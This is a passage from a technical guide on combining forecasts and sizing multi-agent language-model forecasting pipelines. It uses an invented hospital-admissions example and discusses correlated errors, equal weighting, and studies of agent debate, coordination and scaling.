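The spread can't be negative, so the average's squared error is never larger than the members' mean squared error. But the average can still be less accurate than the best member. If 60 patients had arrived, the average would have missed by 8 and the third model by only 1. The identity also applies to probabilities, because the Brier score is a squared error.

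More spread doesn't necessarily make an average more accurate. If the third model had forecast 80, the spread would have risen from 38 to 234, but the models' mean squared error would have risen from 42 to 315, and the average would have missed by 9. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, warns against assuming otherwise and cites forecasting data in which a larger spread went with a larger error.

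### How much correlated errors limit the gain

Over many forecasts, the benefit of averaging depends on the error correlation, the degree to which two forecasters go wrong on the same cases. Suppose $n$ forecasts are neither too high nor too low on average, each has error variance $\sigma^2$, and each pair has error correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average's error adds up $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances and divides by $n^2$:

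$$\frac{n\sigma^2+n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2}=\sigma^2\left[\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{n}\right]$$

Averaging forecasts reduces error variance less when their errors are positively correlated. If each forecast's error has variance σ², the average of $m$ independent forecasts has error variance σ² / m. For ten forecasts whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, the error variance of the average is σ² × (0.8 + 0.02) = 0.82σ². Averaging these ten forecasts therefore reduces variance only as much as averaging 1 / 0.82, or about 1.2, independent ones.

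Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, described dependent sources in this way, as equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. The number can be very small:

| Error correlation | Worth of 3 forecasts | Worth of 10 | Worth of an unlimited number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | No limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
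| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

If each forecast has a typical error (standard deviation) of 10 patients, averaging ten forecasts with independent errors reduces it to 3.2 patients. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.8, averaging ten forecasts reduces it only to 9.1.

The formula also shows why the first few extra forecasts help most. For any correlation below 1, two forecasts give half the improvement that an unlimited number would give, five give 80% and fifteen 93%.

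Language models tend to have highly correlated errors. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, without search results. The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.77, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro gives as usual for people. The three models were therefore worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable on event questions. For example, two forecasters who both give a coin toss a 50% chance of heads will have identical errors whichever way it lands. The models tested are old, and newer ones that do their own searches may differ more.

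### Why equal weights are hard to beat

A natural next step is to give better forecasts more weight. Bates and Granger did this in 1969 in *The Combination of Forecasts*. They combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers, with weights based on past errors, and found that the combination could have a lower mean squared error than either set. If the two forecasts have error standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the best weight on the first is

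$$w_1=\frac{\sigma_2^2-\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

and the second gets the rest. When the two are equally good, the best weight is one half.

The difficulty is that nobody knows the true values. Suppose two hospital models are equally good, with typical errors of 10 patients and an error correlation of 0.8. After 13 weekly forecasts, their typical errors happen to look like 9 and 11. Luck would produce a gap at least this wide more than a quarter of the time. An agent could set the weights in several ways:

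| Basis for the weights | Weights | True typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Better-looking model alone | 100% and 0% | 10.0 |
| Estimated errors and their correlation | 96% and 4% | 9.9 |
| Estimated errors only | 60% and 40% | 9.5 |
| None (equal weights) | 50% and 50% | 9.5 |

Using the full formula loses nearly all the benefit of averaging because a lucky quarter counts as a real difference in skill. Ignoring the correlation does almost no harm.

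On real data too, simple combinations of forecasts often do about as well as complex ones. Clemen (1989) found this in *Combining forecasts*, a review of more than 200 works. Newbold and Granger reported in 1974 that weights based on estimated correlations performed poorly. In a later competition with 1,001 economic series, the simple average beat the other combination the organisers tested. Stock and Watson named this repeated finding the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004.

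Equal weights often beat estimated "optimal" weights when forecasts are combined, a result known as the forecast combination puzzle. Smith and Wallis (2009), in *A Simple Explanation of the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, attribute it to errors in estimating the weights from limited data, and support the common advice to ignore correlations between forecast errors. Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues (2014), in *The Forecast Combination Puzzle*, show that estimated weights may not even improve on the original forecasts. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, cites work showing that the advantage of the best weights over equal ones is often too small to make up for the estimation error. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) explains that weights that suited the past may also not suit the future, because the world changes.

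*Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) shows that standard tests can barely detect when one set of weights is better than another for the same models, because the uncertainty in the models themselves is much larger than the effect of the weights.

Equal weights can still be a bad choice when one forecast is much less accurate than the others. If two models have typical errors of 8 and 10 patients, their plain average is more accurate than the better model only when the correlation between their errors is below about 0.58. At a correlation of 0.8 or above, the weaker model should get no positive weight. A sensible rule is to drop forecasts that are clearly less accurate than a benchmark and weight the rest equally.

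Douven reports an apparent exception to the puzzle. He asked 15 language models for probabilities without letting them search, used 160 questions to estimate weights, and tested the weights on 94 later ones. The weighted combination had a Brier score of 0.241, against 0.313 for the plain average. A model's weight was related to how much its errors differed from the other models' errors, and hardly at all to its accuracy. But the weighted combination did only slightly better than always answering 50%, which takes no information and would have scored 0.25. It beat the plain average on just 46 of the 94 questions, and much of its gain could have come from pulling overconfident forecasts back towards 50%.

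### When an agent sets the weights by judgement

An agent that sets weights by judgement faces the same problem, often with less information than a formula would use. In TimeSeriesScientist, Zhao and colleagues give GPT-4o a list of methods that doesn't include a plain average, although GPT-4o could still choose equal weights. They ask it to justify its weights but not to compare them with equal weights. Even a convincing justification for weights of 40%, 35% and 25% wouldn't show that they are better than equal weights.

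The most direct test of this kind of judgement comes from event questions. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, describe a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. Ten agents search for news and forecast the same event independently, and the system then merges their probabilities. On 498 ForecastBench questions, the researchers compared several ways of doing this:

| Method | Brier score |
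|---|---|
| One forecast, chosen at random | 0.1182 to 0.1199 |
| Language model picks the best of ten | 0.1191 |
| Language model reads all ten and writes its own | 0.1168 |
| Plain average of ten | 0.1140 |
| Median of ten | 0.1138 |
| Language model runs new searches to settle disagreements | 0.1125 |

The first row gives a range because two of the comparisons produced different figures. A language model that only read and judged the ten forecasts did worse than the plain average. Alur and colleagues found that it gave too much weight to outliers. The best method added information by looking up a disputed fact or how often similar events occur. It also kept the plain average unless the language model was highly confident in its revision. A combination agent could similarly weight forecasts equally by default, unless new evidence justifies a change.

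*REATS* (2026) fine-tunes a language model to set weights for combining time-series models, using a description of the series, similar past series and information about each candidate model. Training on many series could supply evidence that a single short series lacks, but the weights would still need to beat equal weights on new data.

### What language-model forecasters gain from averaging

A pipeline can also average repeated runs of one language model, since its answers vary between runs. Alur and colleagues tested this on 1,610 questions from a prediction market, drawing from 50 runs per question. The Brier score improved sharply from one run to five and modestly from five to fifteen, which is consistent with the correlation formula.

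On the ForecastBench questions, averaging ten runs reduced the Brier score from 0.1182 to 0.1140. If the Brier score is used as the error variance, the formula implies an error correlation of about 0.96 between runs. Averaging an unlimited number of runs would then give a score of about 0.1135, slightly worse than the 0.1125 that the system achieved with new searches. The differences are small, but they suggest that a few extra searches can improve the score more than any number of extra runs.

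*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger gain with a forecaster based on GPT-5.1. Averaging ten runs reduced the forecaster's Brier score by 6.6%. The reduction was 9.3% when the researchers also asked related questions, such as whether a candidate will win by at least 1% and by at least 5%, and trained a small model to reconcile the answers. It was only 2.7% when that model was given the probabilities without the reasoning behind them, so the reasoning contained useful information that an average of the numbers would lose.

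Combining forecasts from different models should help more than rerunning one model, if the models' errors differ. Aitchison and colleagues, from the forecasting company Mantic, tested this on 113 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament. They had up to three forecasts per question from each of five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and an open model they had fine-tuned for forecasting. They scored all 101 possible combinations of five forecasts.

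The best team had two forecasts from the fine-tuned model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Aitchison and colleagues measured each model's contribution by comparing this team with the best team without that model. Leaving out Grok lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where always answering 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out the fine-tuned model lowered it by 0.6 points, and leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini lowered it by less than 0.1. Grok ranked third in accuracy on its own, but its forecasts were less like the others'.

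The ranking is more reliable than the exact figures, which have no confidence intervals. Aitchison and colleagues also chose the best of 101 teams using the same 113 questions they used to score it, so its lead includes some selection error.

Two other studies found much less benefit from mixing models. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) gave four models the same stored search results for questions from prediction markets. On 144 settled questions, the average of their forecasts had a Brier score of 0.219 and the median had 0.215, compared with 0.217 for the best single model and 0.176 for the market price. The four models' individual scores averaged 0.225, so by the identity the spread of their forecasts was only about 0.006.

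In *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026), seven models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup. The probabilities from different models had an average correlation of 0.943. This is a correlation between forecasts, so it can't be used directly in the formula for errors, but it shows that the models disagreed little, which limits what averaging can gain. The average forecast improved on the typical model by 0.0047 on a three-outcome Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, and it was not significantly better than any single model.

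The studies used different questions, so their scores aren't comparable, but the percentage gains give a rough idea of scale:

| Study | Forecasts averaged | Reduction in Brier score compared with a typical member |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 10 runs of one system | 6.6% |
| Alur and colleagues | 10 runs of one system | 3.6% |
| Tao and colleagues | 4 different models | About 3% |
| Schröder and colleagues | 7 different models | About 1% |

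These results are compatible with Mantic's. Most of Mantic's benefit came from Grok and a specially trained model, and ForecastGym included neither. The World Cup study included a newer version of Grok but still found little benefit, so a model that stands out on one set of questions may not stand out on another.

Better evidence had a larger effect than averaging in both of the weaker studies. Web access improved the World Cup forecasts by 0.023, about five times as much as averaging did. In ForecastGym, switching the search provider changed one model's Brier score by up to 0.043. The providers returned largely different pages, and Tao and colleagues suggest pooling results from several of them, but they did not test this.

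Adding a less accurate forecast to a more accurate one can still improve the result. On Alur and colleagues' prediction-market questions, their system scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111 (lower is better). A combination with about a third of the weight on the system scored 0.106. In ForecastGym, by contrast, giving the models even a fifth of the weight did not improve on the market price.

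### What averaging cannot repair

Averaging reduces only the errors that differ between forecasts. If a data-cleaning mistake makes every model's forecast 20 patients too low, and each model also has an independent error, typically 6 patients, averaging reduces the independent errors but leaves the 20-patient error unchanged.

One model's typical error: √(20² + 6²) = 20.9 patients.
Average of ten models: √(20² + 6²/10) = 20.1 patients.

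Combining a thousand models would still leave an error of 20. For the same reason, combining three models could not help when the data-cleaning step had capped the recent rise in admissions.

Two models can make quite different errors for years and then both fail the first time a cleaning agent erases a real change in the data, so past error correlations may not reveal this risk. A combination agent needs at least one forecast made from the original series, and preferably one made from another source, such as ambulance calls.

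Event forecasters can make errors because of the evidence they retrieve. One ForecastGym question was about an album's first-week sales. All four search providers returned projections of at most 46,000 units, and the album sold 61,000. The market probability of sales above 50,000 had been 99%. Averaging forecasts based on the four providers' results would not have supplied the missing sales data.

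Models can also share a bias that comes from their training. The three models in Spiro's study overestimated the chance of a "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, so their combined forecast would have been about 11 points too high. Alur and colleagues found a different bias, with forecasts too close to 50%. After averaging, they corrected it by multiplying the log-odds by √3, which turns 70% into 81%. This reduced the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger improvement than averaging had produced. But when Yuan and colleagues tried a similar correction on their forecaster, its Brier score got 1.7% worse. Before correcting for a bias, a team should check on past questions that its own system has it.

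### When agreement should not raise confidence

Suppose an event starts with a 50% chance, and two forecasters each put it at 80% after reading a report. If the reports are independent, each multiplies the odds by 4, so together they justify odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. If both forecasters read the same report, the combined forecast should still be 80%. *Combining Overlapping Information* studies experts whose opinions depend on shared information in this way.

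The same applies to the range around a numerical forecast. With typical errors of 10 patients and an error correlation of 0.8, the ten hospital models would typically give forecasts about 4 patients from their average, but the average would typically miss by 9. An agent that used the models' disagreement as its margin of error would report a range less than half as wide as it should be. GPT-4o could easily make this mistake in TimeSeriesScientist, because it has to state its confidence in the combination from a prompt that contains little more than the forecasts.

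Agreement can also increase without any gain in accuracy. In ForecastGym, the four models' forecasts moved closer together as events approached, but the Brier score of their average barely changed. Before a September interest-rate decision by Norway's central bank, all four models lowered their probability of a rate rise, with repeated references to softer inflation in their notes. The market's probability went up, and the bank raised rates.

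A combination agent should not treat agreement between models as a reason to narrow its range if the models were fitted to the same cleaned data, were given the same articles or are runs of the same language model. The same applies if the agents have seen each other's answers, as in a debate. Agreement is stronger evidence when the forecasts rest on separate data, such as when one uses past admissions and another uses current ambulance calls.

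A team with enough past forecasts can check whether the combined forecast's errors were smaller on days when the models agreed closely than on other days. If the errors were just as large on days of close agreement, the agent should set its range from the combined forecast's past errors and ignore how closely the models agree.

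## How many agents to use

Averaging ten runs of a forecaster costs about ten times as much as one run. Agents that work together also have to pass information about their work to each other, which takes time and can lose details. Whether adding another agent is worth these drawbacks depends on its job.

### Three reasons to add an agent

An extra agent can take over part of the work. In the hospital's pipeline, the analysis agent cleans the admissions data and the selection agent searches for a model, so each has a smaller job. But the selection agent receives only what the analysis agent passes on. Dividing the work further stops helping when most of the tasks can't start until others finish.

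Several agents can also do the same job so that a program can average their results. The agents don't need to communicate. The cost rises in proportion to the number of agents, but the first few repeats help most.

An agent can also check another agent's work, which requires a second reading and time to deal with any false alarms. Further checks of the same kind add little, as with the later gates in the financial pipeline.

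Many systems combine these jobs. In a debate, for example, several agents answer the same question and then criticise each other's answers. If the debate beats a single agent, the improvement may come only from answering the question several times.

### An experiment with 260 configurations

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of agent group. The study tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four sets of tasks, and eight of those models on two more, making 260 configurations in all. It was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*.

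The groups usually had three working agents. A turn is one round of reasoning and response.

| Arrangement | How the agents work | Average success | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 46.6% | 7.2 |
| Independent | Agents work alone and a program joins their answers | 37.0% | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | Agents debate over several rounds | 47.7% | 26.1 |
| Centralised | A coordinator assigns and checks the work | 46.3% | 27.7 |
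| Hybrid | A coordinator, plus messages between agents | 45.2% | 44.3 |

On average, the groups did no better than a single agent, but the results varied widely between tasks. The changes below are relative to the single agent's success rate.

| Task | Single agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
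| Computer administration | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |

In financial analysis, success rose from 34.9% to 63.1% with a coordinator. In planning, it fell from 56.8% to 17.0% with independent agents.

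The agents' logs suggest why. To build a wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. In a group, one agent researched the recipe, another checked an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third did the crafting, although only the third was needed. For a question about a merger, however, a single agent searched one source after another and didn't research the question broadly enough. A group could study regulatory news, company filings and the effects on operations at the same time.

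Several agents can look for different evidence at the same time when forecasting an event. Forecasting hospital admissions is more sequential, because an agent can't choose a model until the data are clean or combine forecasts until they have been made.

Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement the same tools and tried to match the amount of computing, at an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per task, but the match seems to have been loose. Their settings allowed a single agent at most 10 steps, while a centralised group of three agents under a coordinator could take up to 45 (3 × 3 × 5). The centralised groups also used almost four times as many turns as the single agent.

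*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives a rule for comparisons in which a group of agents uses more resources than a single agent. If the group still does worse, that is good evidence against the way it was organised, but if it does better, the extra resources may be the reason. The losses in planning are therefore more convincing than the gains in financial analysis, where a single agent with 45 steps might have closed some of the gap.

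### The 45% ceiling

Kim and colleagues also conclude that adding agents tends to make results worse once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. A capable agent leaves fewer mistakes for the others to correct, but coordinating them still adds overhead.

The 45% comes from a regression, a formula fitted to all 260 results. In simplified form, the effect of adding agents is

$$0.040-0.236\,P$$

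where $P$ is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations from the average. The effect is zero when $P$ = 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

This threshold is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.040 estimate runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the point where extra agents stop helping could be well above or below 45%. The evidence for any ceiling also weakens once the analysis allows for the small number of task sets, which raises the p-value for the 0.236 estimate from 0.004 to 0.105.

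Kim and colleagues still call the ceiling their most robust finding, because the single agent's success rate remains a significant predictor in the stricter analysis. But that result mainly shows that tasks easy for one agent are also easy for groups. The office tasks are also an exception to the ceiling, since debating agents did better than a single agent that already succeeded 62.9% of the time.

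A hospital can't apply the 45% directly, because a forecast of 52 admissions doesn't succeed or fail in this sense. It can instead compare a single agent's error with the unavoidable daily variation in admissions. If the two are already close, adding agents can improve the forecast only slightly.

### What the error factor measures

The study found that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for debating agents and 4.4 times for agents with a coordinator. Independent agents could not have given 17 times as many wrong answers as a single agent, because a single agent failed on 53.4% of tasks and no group could fail even twice as often.

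The factor comes from the agents' working logs. Kim and colleagues describe it as a measure of the extra work caused by coordination failures, estimated from the tokens in those logs. For final answers, they use a simpler ratio, the group's failure rate divided by the single agent's:

Independent agents: (1 − 0.370) / (1 − 0.466) = 1.18.
Centralised agents: (1 − 0.463) / (1 − 0.466) = 1.01.

Independent agents therefore failed about 18% more often than a single agent, while agents with a coordinator failed about as often as a single agent. The measure that gave the 17.2 figure doesn't predict success after controlling for the other measures of coordination (p = 0.658).

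These results are not evidence against averaging independent forecasts, because the program joined the three agents' answers together without voting on, averaging or comparing them. Errors in opposite directions therefore could not cancel.

A coordinator reduced some kinds of mistake. Agents working alone left out information they had already established in 15.8% to 25.2% of cases, compared with 8.3% under a coordinator. But coordination also introduced new failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, in 1.8% of cases with a coordinator and 12.4% in the hybrid groups. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) describes a similar problem in programming, where two models working together did worse than one alone.

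### From one agent to nine

Kim and colleagues also tested groups of one, three, five, seven and nine agents with two Google models. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and worse with nine. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro gained little from having more than five agents when the group had a coordinator, and its debating groups did best at a smaller size than Flash's.

The number of turns grows faster than the number of agents. For $n$ agents, the fitted formula is

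$$T=2.72\,(n+0.5)^{1.724}$$

The formula gives about 24 turns for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten. The figures for six and ten are extrapolations, because the formula was fitted to smaller groups. If the total budget is fixed, each extra agent leaves less of it for the task itself.

The study's full formula for predicting success is only modestly accurate. It explains about 37% of the variation in success rates among configurations left out of the fitting (cross-validated R² = 0.373). A much simpler version, which uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36%, so the detailed measures of coordination add almost nothing to the prediction.

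The full formula was better at choosing between arrangements. It picked the best one for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with the 20% expected from random guessing, but those configurations came from the same task sets used to fit the formula. When Kim and colleagues tried three newer models on the web research tasks, the formula recommended the hybrid arrangement for all three, but that arrangement wasn't the best for any of them.

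On the same tasks, the best group beat a single agent by 3 percentage points with GPT-5.2 and by 14 with each of two Gemini 3.0 models. Choosing the best of four groups after seeing 100 results can inflate the gain by up to about 5 points through luck alone, so the GPT-5.2 gain may not be real, though the Gemini gains are harder to explain by luck. A forecasting team should therefore test its own model on its own task before it chooses a number of agents.

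### Five ways to organise the same forecaster

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, ran a direct comparison on forecasting. They used Claude Opus 4.6 for every agent and asked for the probabilities of 100 events on the prediction market Polymarket, all resolved after the model's training data ended. The agents could look up each question's details and past market prices but could not search the web.

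In the pipeline, a researcher, an analyst and a forecaster worked in turn. In the independent design, three agents forecast separately and a program combined their answers. The orchestrator gave parts of the question to specialists and merged their work. In the debate, three agents saw and criticised each other's forecasts. In the consensus design, the agents kept revising their forecasts until their probabilities were within 5 percentage points of each other or they had completed three rounds.

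| Design | Brier score | Cost per question | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-stage pipeline | 0.153 | $0.36 | 0.013 | 0.109 |
| Three independent forecasters | 0.159 | $0.10 | 0.020 | 0.110 |
| Orchestrator and specialists | 0.162 | $0.31 | 0.025 | 0.112 |
| Debate | 0.170 | $0.23 | 0.020 | 0.100 |
| Forced consensus | 0.181 | $0.10 | 0.026 | 0.094 |
| Market price | 0.152 | – | – | – |

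The last two columns show two parts of the Brier score. Calibration error measures how far the stated probabilities are from the actual frequencies, for example when events given an 80% chance happen only 60% of the time. Discrimination measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. The Brier score equals the calibration error minus the discrimination, plus the uncertainty of the questions, which is the same for every design.

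Pipeline: 0.249 + 0.013 − 0.109 = 0.153.
Forced consensus: 0.249 + 0.026 − 0.094 = 0.181.

The pipeline was better calibrated than the three independent forecasters but no better at discriminating between events that happened and events that didn't. Debate and consensus had the weakest discrimination. The calibration and discrimination figures are rough estimates because each comes from groups of only about ten questions.

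None of the ten comparisons between designs found a statistically significant difference. The smallest p-value was 0.075, before correcting for multiple comparisons. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov estimate that it would take about 500 questions to confirm that forced consensus is worse than the other designs, and roughly 2,000 or more to detect a difference between the pipeline and the independent forecasters. The independent forecasters and the orchestrator were so close that telling them apart would take more than a million questions.

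The difference in cost is much clearer. The pipeline used 3.6 times as many tokens as the independent forecasters, largely because each stage had to reread the question, the data and the earlier work. For $0.36, a team could run about eleven independent forecasters instead of three, but the study didn't test this option. It also didn't test a single forecaster, so it can't show whether three agents are better than one.

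The agents could see market prices from up to about a day before each event was resolved, and had little other information. Copying the latest price they could see would have scored 0.152, better than all five designs, so the experiment mostly measures how much each design worsened a good forecast it already had. With web search, a pipeline whose researcher finds new information might do considerably better.

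### Debate and forced consensus

Discussion can go wrong on individual questions. One was whether US crude oil would hit a low of $100 a barrel in April, which it did. The market put the probability at 59%, the independent forecasters at 58% and the pipeline at 85%, but the debating agents settled on 12% and the consensus agents on 15%.

This question also shows how much one question can change the averages. Its squared error was 0.774 for the debate and 0.023 for the pipeline. Averaged over 100 questions, the difference is about 0.0075, more than two-fifths of the gap between the two designs' Brier scores.

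The consensus agents started with different forecasts of whether Renate Reinsve would be nominated for a Best Actress award and converged on 35%. The other four designs gave probabilities of 83% to 87%, close to the market's 87%, and she was nominated. The pipeline failed in a different way on a bet about the Buffalo Bills' winning margin. The other designs answered 50% because they lacked evidence, but the pipeline's final agent treated the two stages of analysis it had received as evidence and answered 25%, which was wrong.

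Larger studies also suggest that debate often gets credit for the benefits of repetition. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat one answer from a single agent. In 53 of them, the lead disappeared when the single agent could answer several times. An experiment by Choi and colleagues, included in the review, shows the pattern:

| Method | Average accuracy |
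|---|---|
| One answer | 67.0% |
| Majority vote of five answers | 74.7% |
| Debate among five agents | 71.5% |

Debate made the result about 3 percentage points worse than a vote on the five answers the agents gave before debating, and it cost more. The result after debate was still 4.5 points better than a single answer.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a simple model of how this can happen. Suppose that in each round a share $a$ of the agents with a wrong answer switch to the right one, and a share $b$ of those with the right answer switch to a wrong one. If a proportion $p$ are right at the start, the round changes that proportion by

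$$(1-p)\,a-p\,b$$

The change is negative when $p$ is greater than $a/(a+b)$. For example, if 30% of wrong agents are corrected and 10% of right agents are misled, debate helps only when accuracy is below 75%.

Suppose a second agent corrects 30% of the first agent's wrong answers but changes 10% of its right answers to wrong ones. If the first agent is right 60% of the time, adding the second raises accuracy by 6 percentage points (0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.1). If the first agent is right 80% of the time, adding the second lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points (0.2 × 0.3 − 0.8 × 0.1), because there are fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to change.

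This could also explain why groups of capable agents gain less. But in the model, the two rates stay the same however many agents are right, which is unlikely in a real discussion. The model also covers only questions with right and wrong answers. When agents discuss a probability, they can all move towards a compromise that none of the evidence supports.

A fair test should compare a debate with the number of separate answers that would cost the same. For $K$ agents and $T$ rounds, where each agent reads the others' latest messages, that number is

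$$k=KT+(T-1)K(K-1)\,r$$

where $r$ is the answer's share of all the tokens in one prompt and answer. If the prompt has 4,000 tokens and the answer 1,000, then $r$ = 0.2. Two rounds among three agents cost as much as 6 + 6 × 0.2 = 7.2 separate answers. A hospital that wants its forecasters to debate should first check whether the debate beats a plain average of seven.

### Better organisation or more information

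Suppose a team of forecasting agents beats a single agent, but the team ran ten searches and the single agent ran two. The team may have won because it was better organised or because it had read more. Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) argue in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* that a comparison can't separate these explanations unless both sides have the same information. According to Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, this objection applies to most published comparisons. They responded to it by keeping the agents' model and tools the same.

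The argument starts from a mathematical limit. Let $H$ be all the information that enters a system and $M$ the part that reaches the final agent through messages and summaries. If $V$ is the lowest expected error that anyone could achieve with a given set of information, then

$$V(M)\ge V(H)$$

A single forecaster with all the information, $H$, could write the same messages as a team's agents and then make the same decision as the final agent. An ideal forecaster with $H$ can therefore do at least as well as any team that divides $H$ among its agents.

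For probabilities scored by the Brier score, the loss from passing on a summary has an exact size. It is the average squared difference between the best forecast with all the information, $p_H$, and the best forecast from the summary, $p_M$:

$$V(M)-V(H)=\mathrm{E}\left[(p_H-p_M)^2\right]$$

An analysis agent reads reports about influenza. In half of all cases, the full reports justify a 90% probability of an emergency, and in the other half they justify 50%. If the agent writes "signs of an outbreak" every time, the next agent can't tell which kind of case it has, and its best forecast is always 70%. That forecast is always 20 percentage points away from the one the full reports justify, which adds 0.2² = 0.04 to the expected Brier score. This is larger than the gap between the best and worst designs in the Polymarket experiment.

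*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) uses a similar argument to explain why single agents did better than multi-agent systems on questions that require linking several facts, when both had the same budget of reasoning tokens.

The limit applies to an ideal forecaster, but a real language model can overlook an important sentence in a long document. Two agents that each read half the document may therefore do better than one agent that reads all of it. Only a test that gives both setups the same documents and the same budget can show whether they do.

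Giving agents different information doesn't guarantee that they will use it well either. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave each agent part of the evidence for a question with four possible answers. Debate scored higher than a set of separate answers that used less compute, but still below random guessing. The agents apparently failed to share and combine the facts they needed.

New information can make a large difference when an agent does use it. Ao and colleagues had an agent assign service providers to appointments using short reports, and it got five of eight cases right. A second agent that reviewed the plans with the same reports also got five right. A reviewer that could request the full records got all eight right. The sample is tiny, but Ao and colleagues calculated that the first two agents had made the best possible decisions from the short reports, so more discussion of those reports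 could not have improved their expected accuracy.

### When one more agent is justified

An extra agent is justified if it reduces the cost of forecast errors by more than it costs to run, and if the same money would achieve less when spent on the existing agents. A team can apply this rule in four steps:

1. Name the error that the new agent should reduce.
2. Identify what it adds, such as new information, a separate attempt or a test that nobody else performs.
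3. Compare it with the best alternative at the same cost, such as a short program, more time for an existing agent or an average of repeated runs.
4. Test both versions on past forecasts and keep the agent only if the improvement is large enough to matter.

The hospital's pipeline has an analysis agent, a selection agent and a combination agent. The rule gives a different answer for each one, and for three possible additions:

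| Agent | What it adds | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis agent | Judgement about gaps and unusual values | Keep |
| Separate selection agent | A fresh start for a long model search | Compare with one agent doing both jobs |
| Combination agent | Usually nothing beyond an equal-weight average | Replace with a program |
| Agent that searches local news | Information missing from the admissions data | Test first |
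| Two more selection agents | Separate choices of model | Try for a few forecasts and see how much they differ |
| Debate between selection agents | Discussion of the same data | Leave out |

The hardest decision is whether to use a separate agent for model selection. A single agent that both cleans the data and chooses the model can use the original counts instead of relying on a summary. However, a long search might fill its working record with failed attempts and make it lose track of earlier findings. The hospital should test both versions with the same tools and budget. If they are equally accurate, the single agent is better because it involves fewer handoffs in which information can be lost.

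In the invented example, the largest error came from the closure of the neighbouring emergency department, which left the pipeline's monthly forecast about 270 patients too low. The news agent could have discovered the closure. If the agent costs $1 a month and finds one such change in five years, the hospital pays $60 to avoid that error, plus the cost of staff time spent on irrelevant news.

Small improvements are harder to confirm. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of $d$ at the usual 5% significance level, a team needs about

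$$n=7.8\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

forecasts, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between the two versions' errors. If the daily difference has a standard deviation of 4 patients and the hospital hopes for an improvement of 0.5, it needs about 500 days of forecasts, and more if neighbouring days are alike. Past data can supply them for a model search, but a news agent must see only articles published before each forecast date, and its language model may already know what happened.

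The right number of agents also depends on how many forecasts the organisation makes. In the Polymarket experiment, the pipeline cost $0.26 more per question than three independent forecasters. That is negligible for a hospital that makes one forecast a day, but a retailer that forecasts 100,000 products every day would pay an extra $26,000 a day at the same prices. The experiment used 100 questions, which were too few to confirm that the pipeline's forecasts were better.

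## Which agent should check which, and what makes a check independent

A reviewer is worth adding only if it catches errors that the agent it checks missed. Two agents that run on the same language model and read the same summary will often miss the same errors, so a team should consider how a reviewer differs from the agent it checks before deciding how many reviewers to add.

### Five possible checkers

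In the invented hospital example, the analysis agent mistook a real rise in admissions for outliers and lowered four monthly counts from 1,300 to 1,050. Five kinds of checker could review that decision, including a deterministic test, which is a program that always gives the same result on the same data.

| Checker | What it usually sees | What it can catch | Can it stop the pipeline? |
|---|---|---|---|
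| The same agent, asked to look again | Its own working record | Slips, such as a skipped step | Yes, by reversing its own decision |
| A second agent with the same language model | The first agent's output | Mistakes that vary from run to run | Only if the pipeline waits for its verdict |
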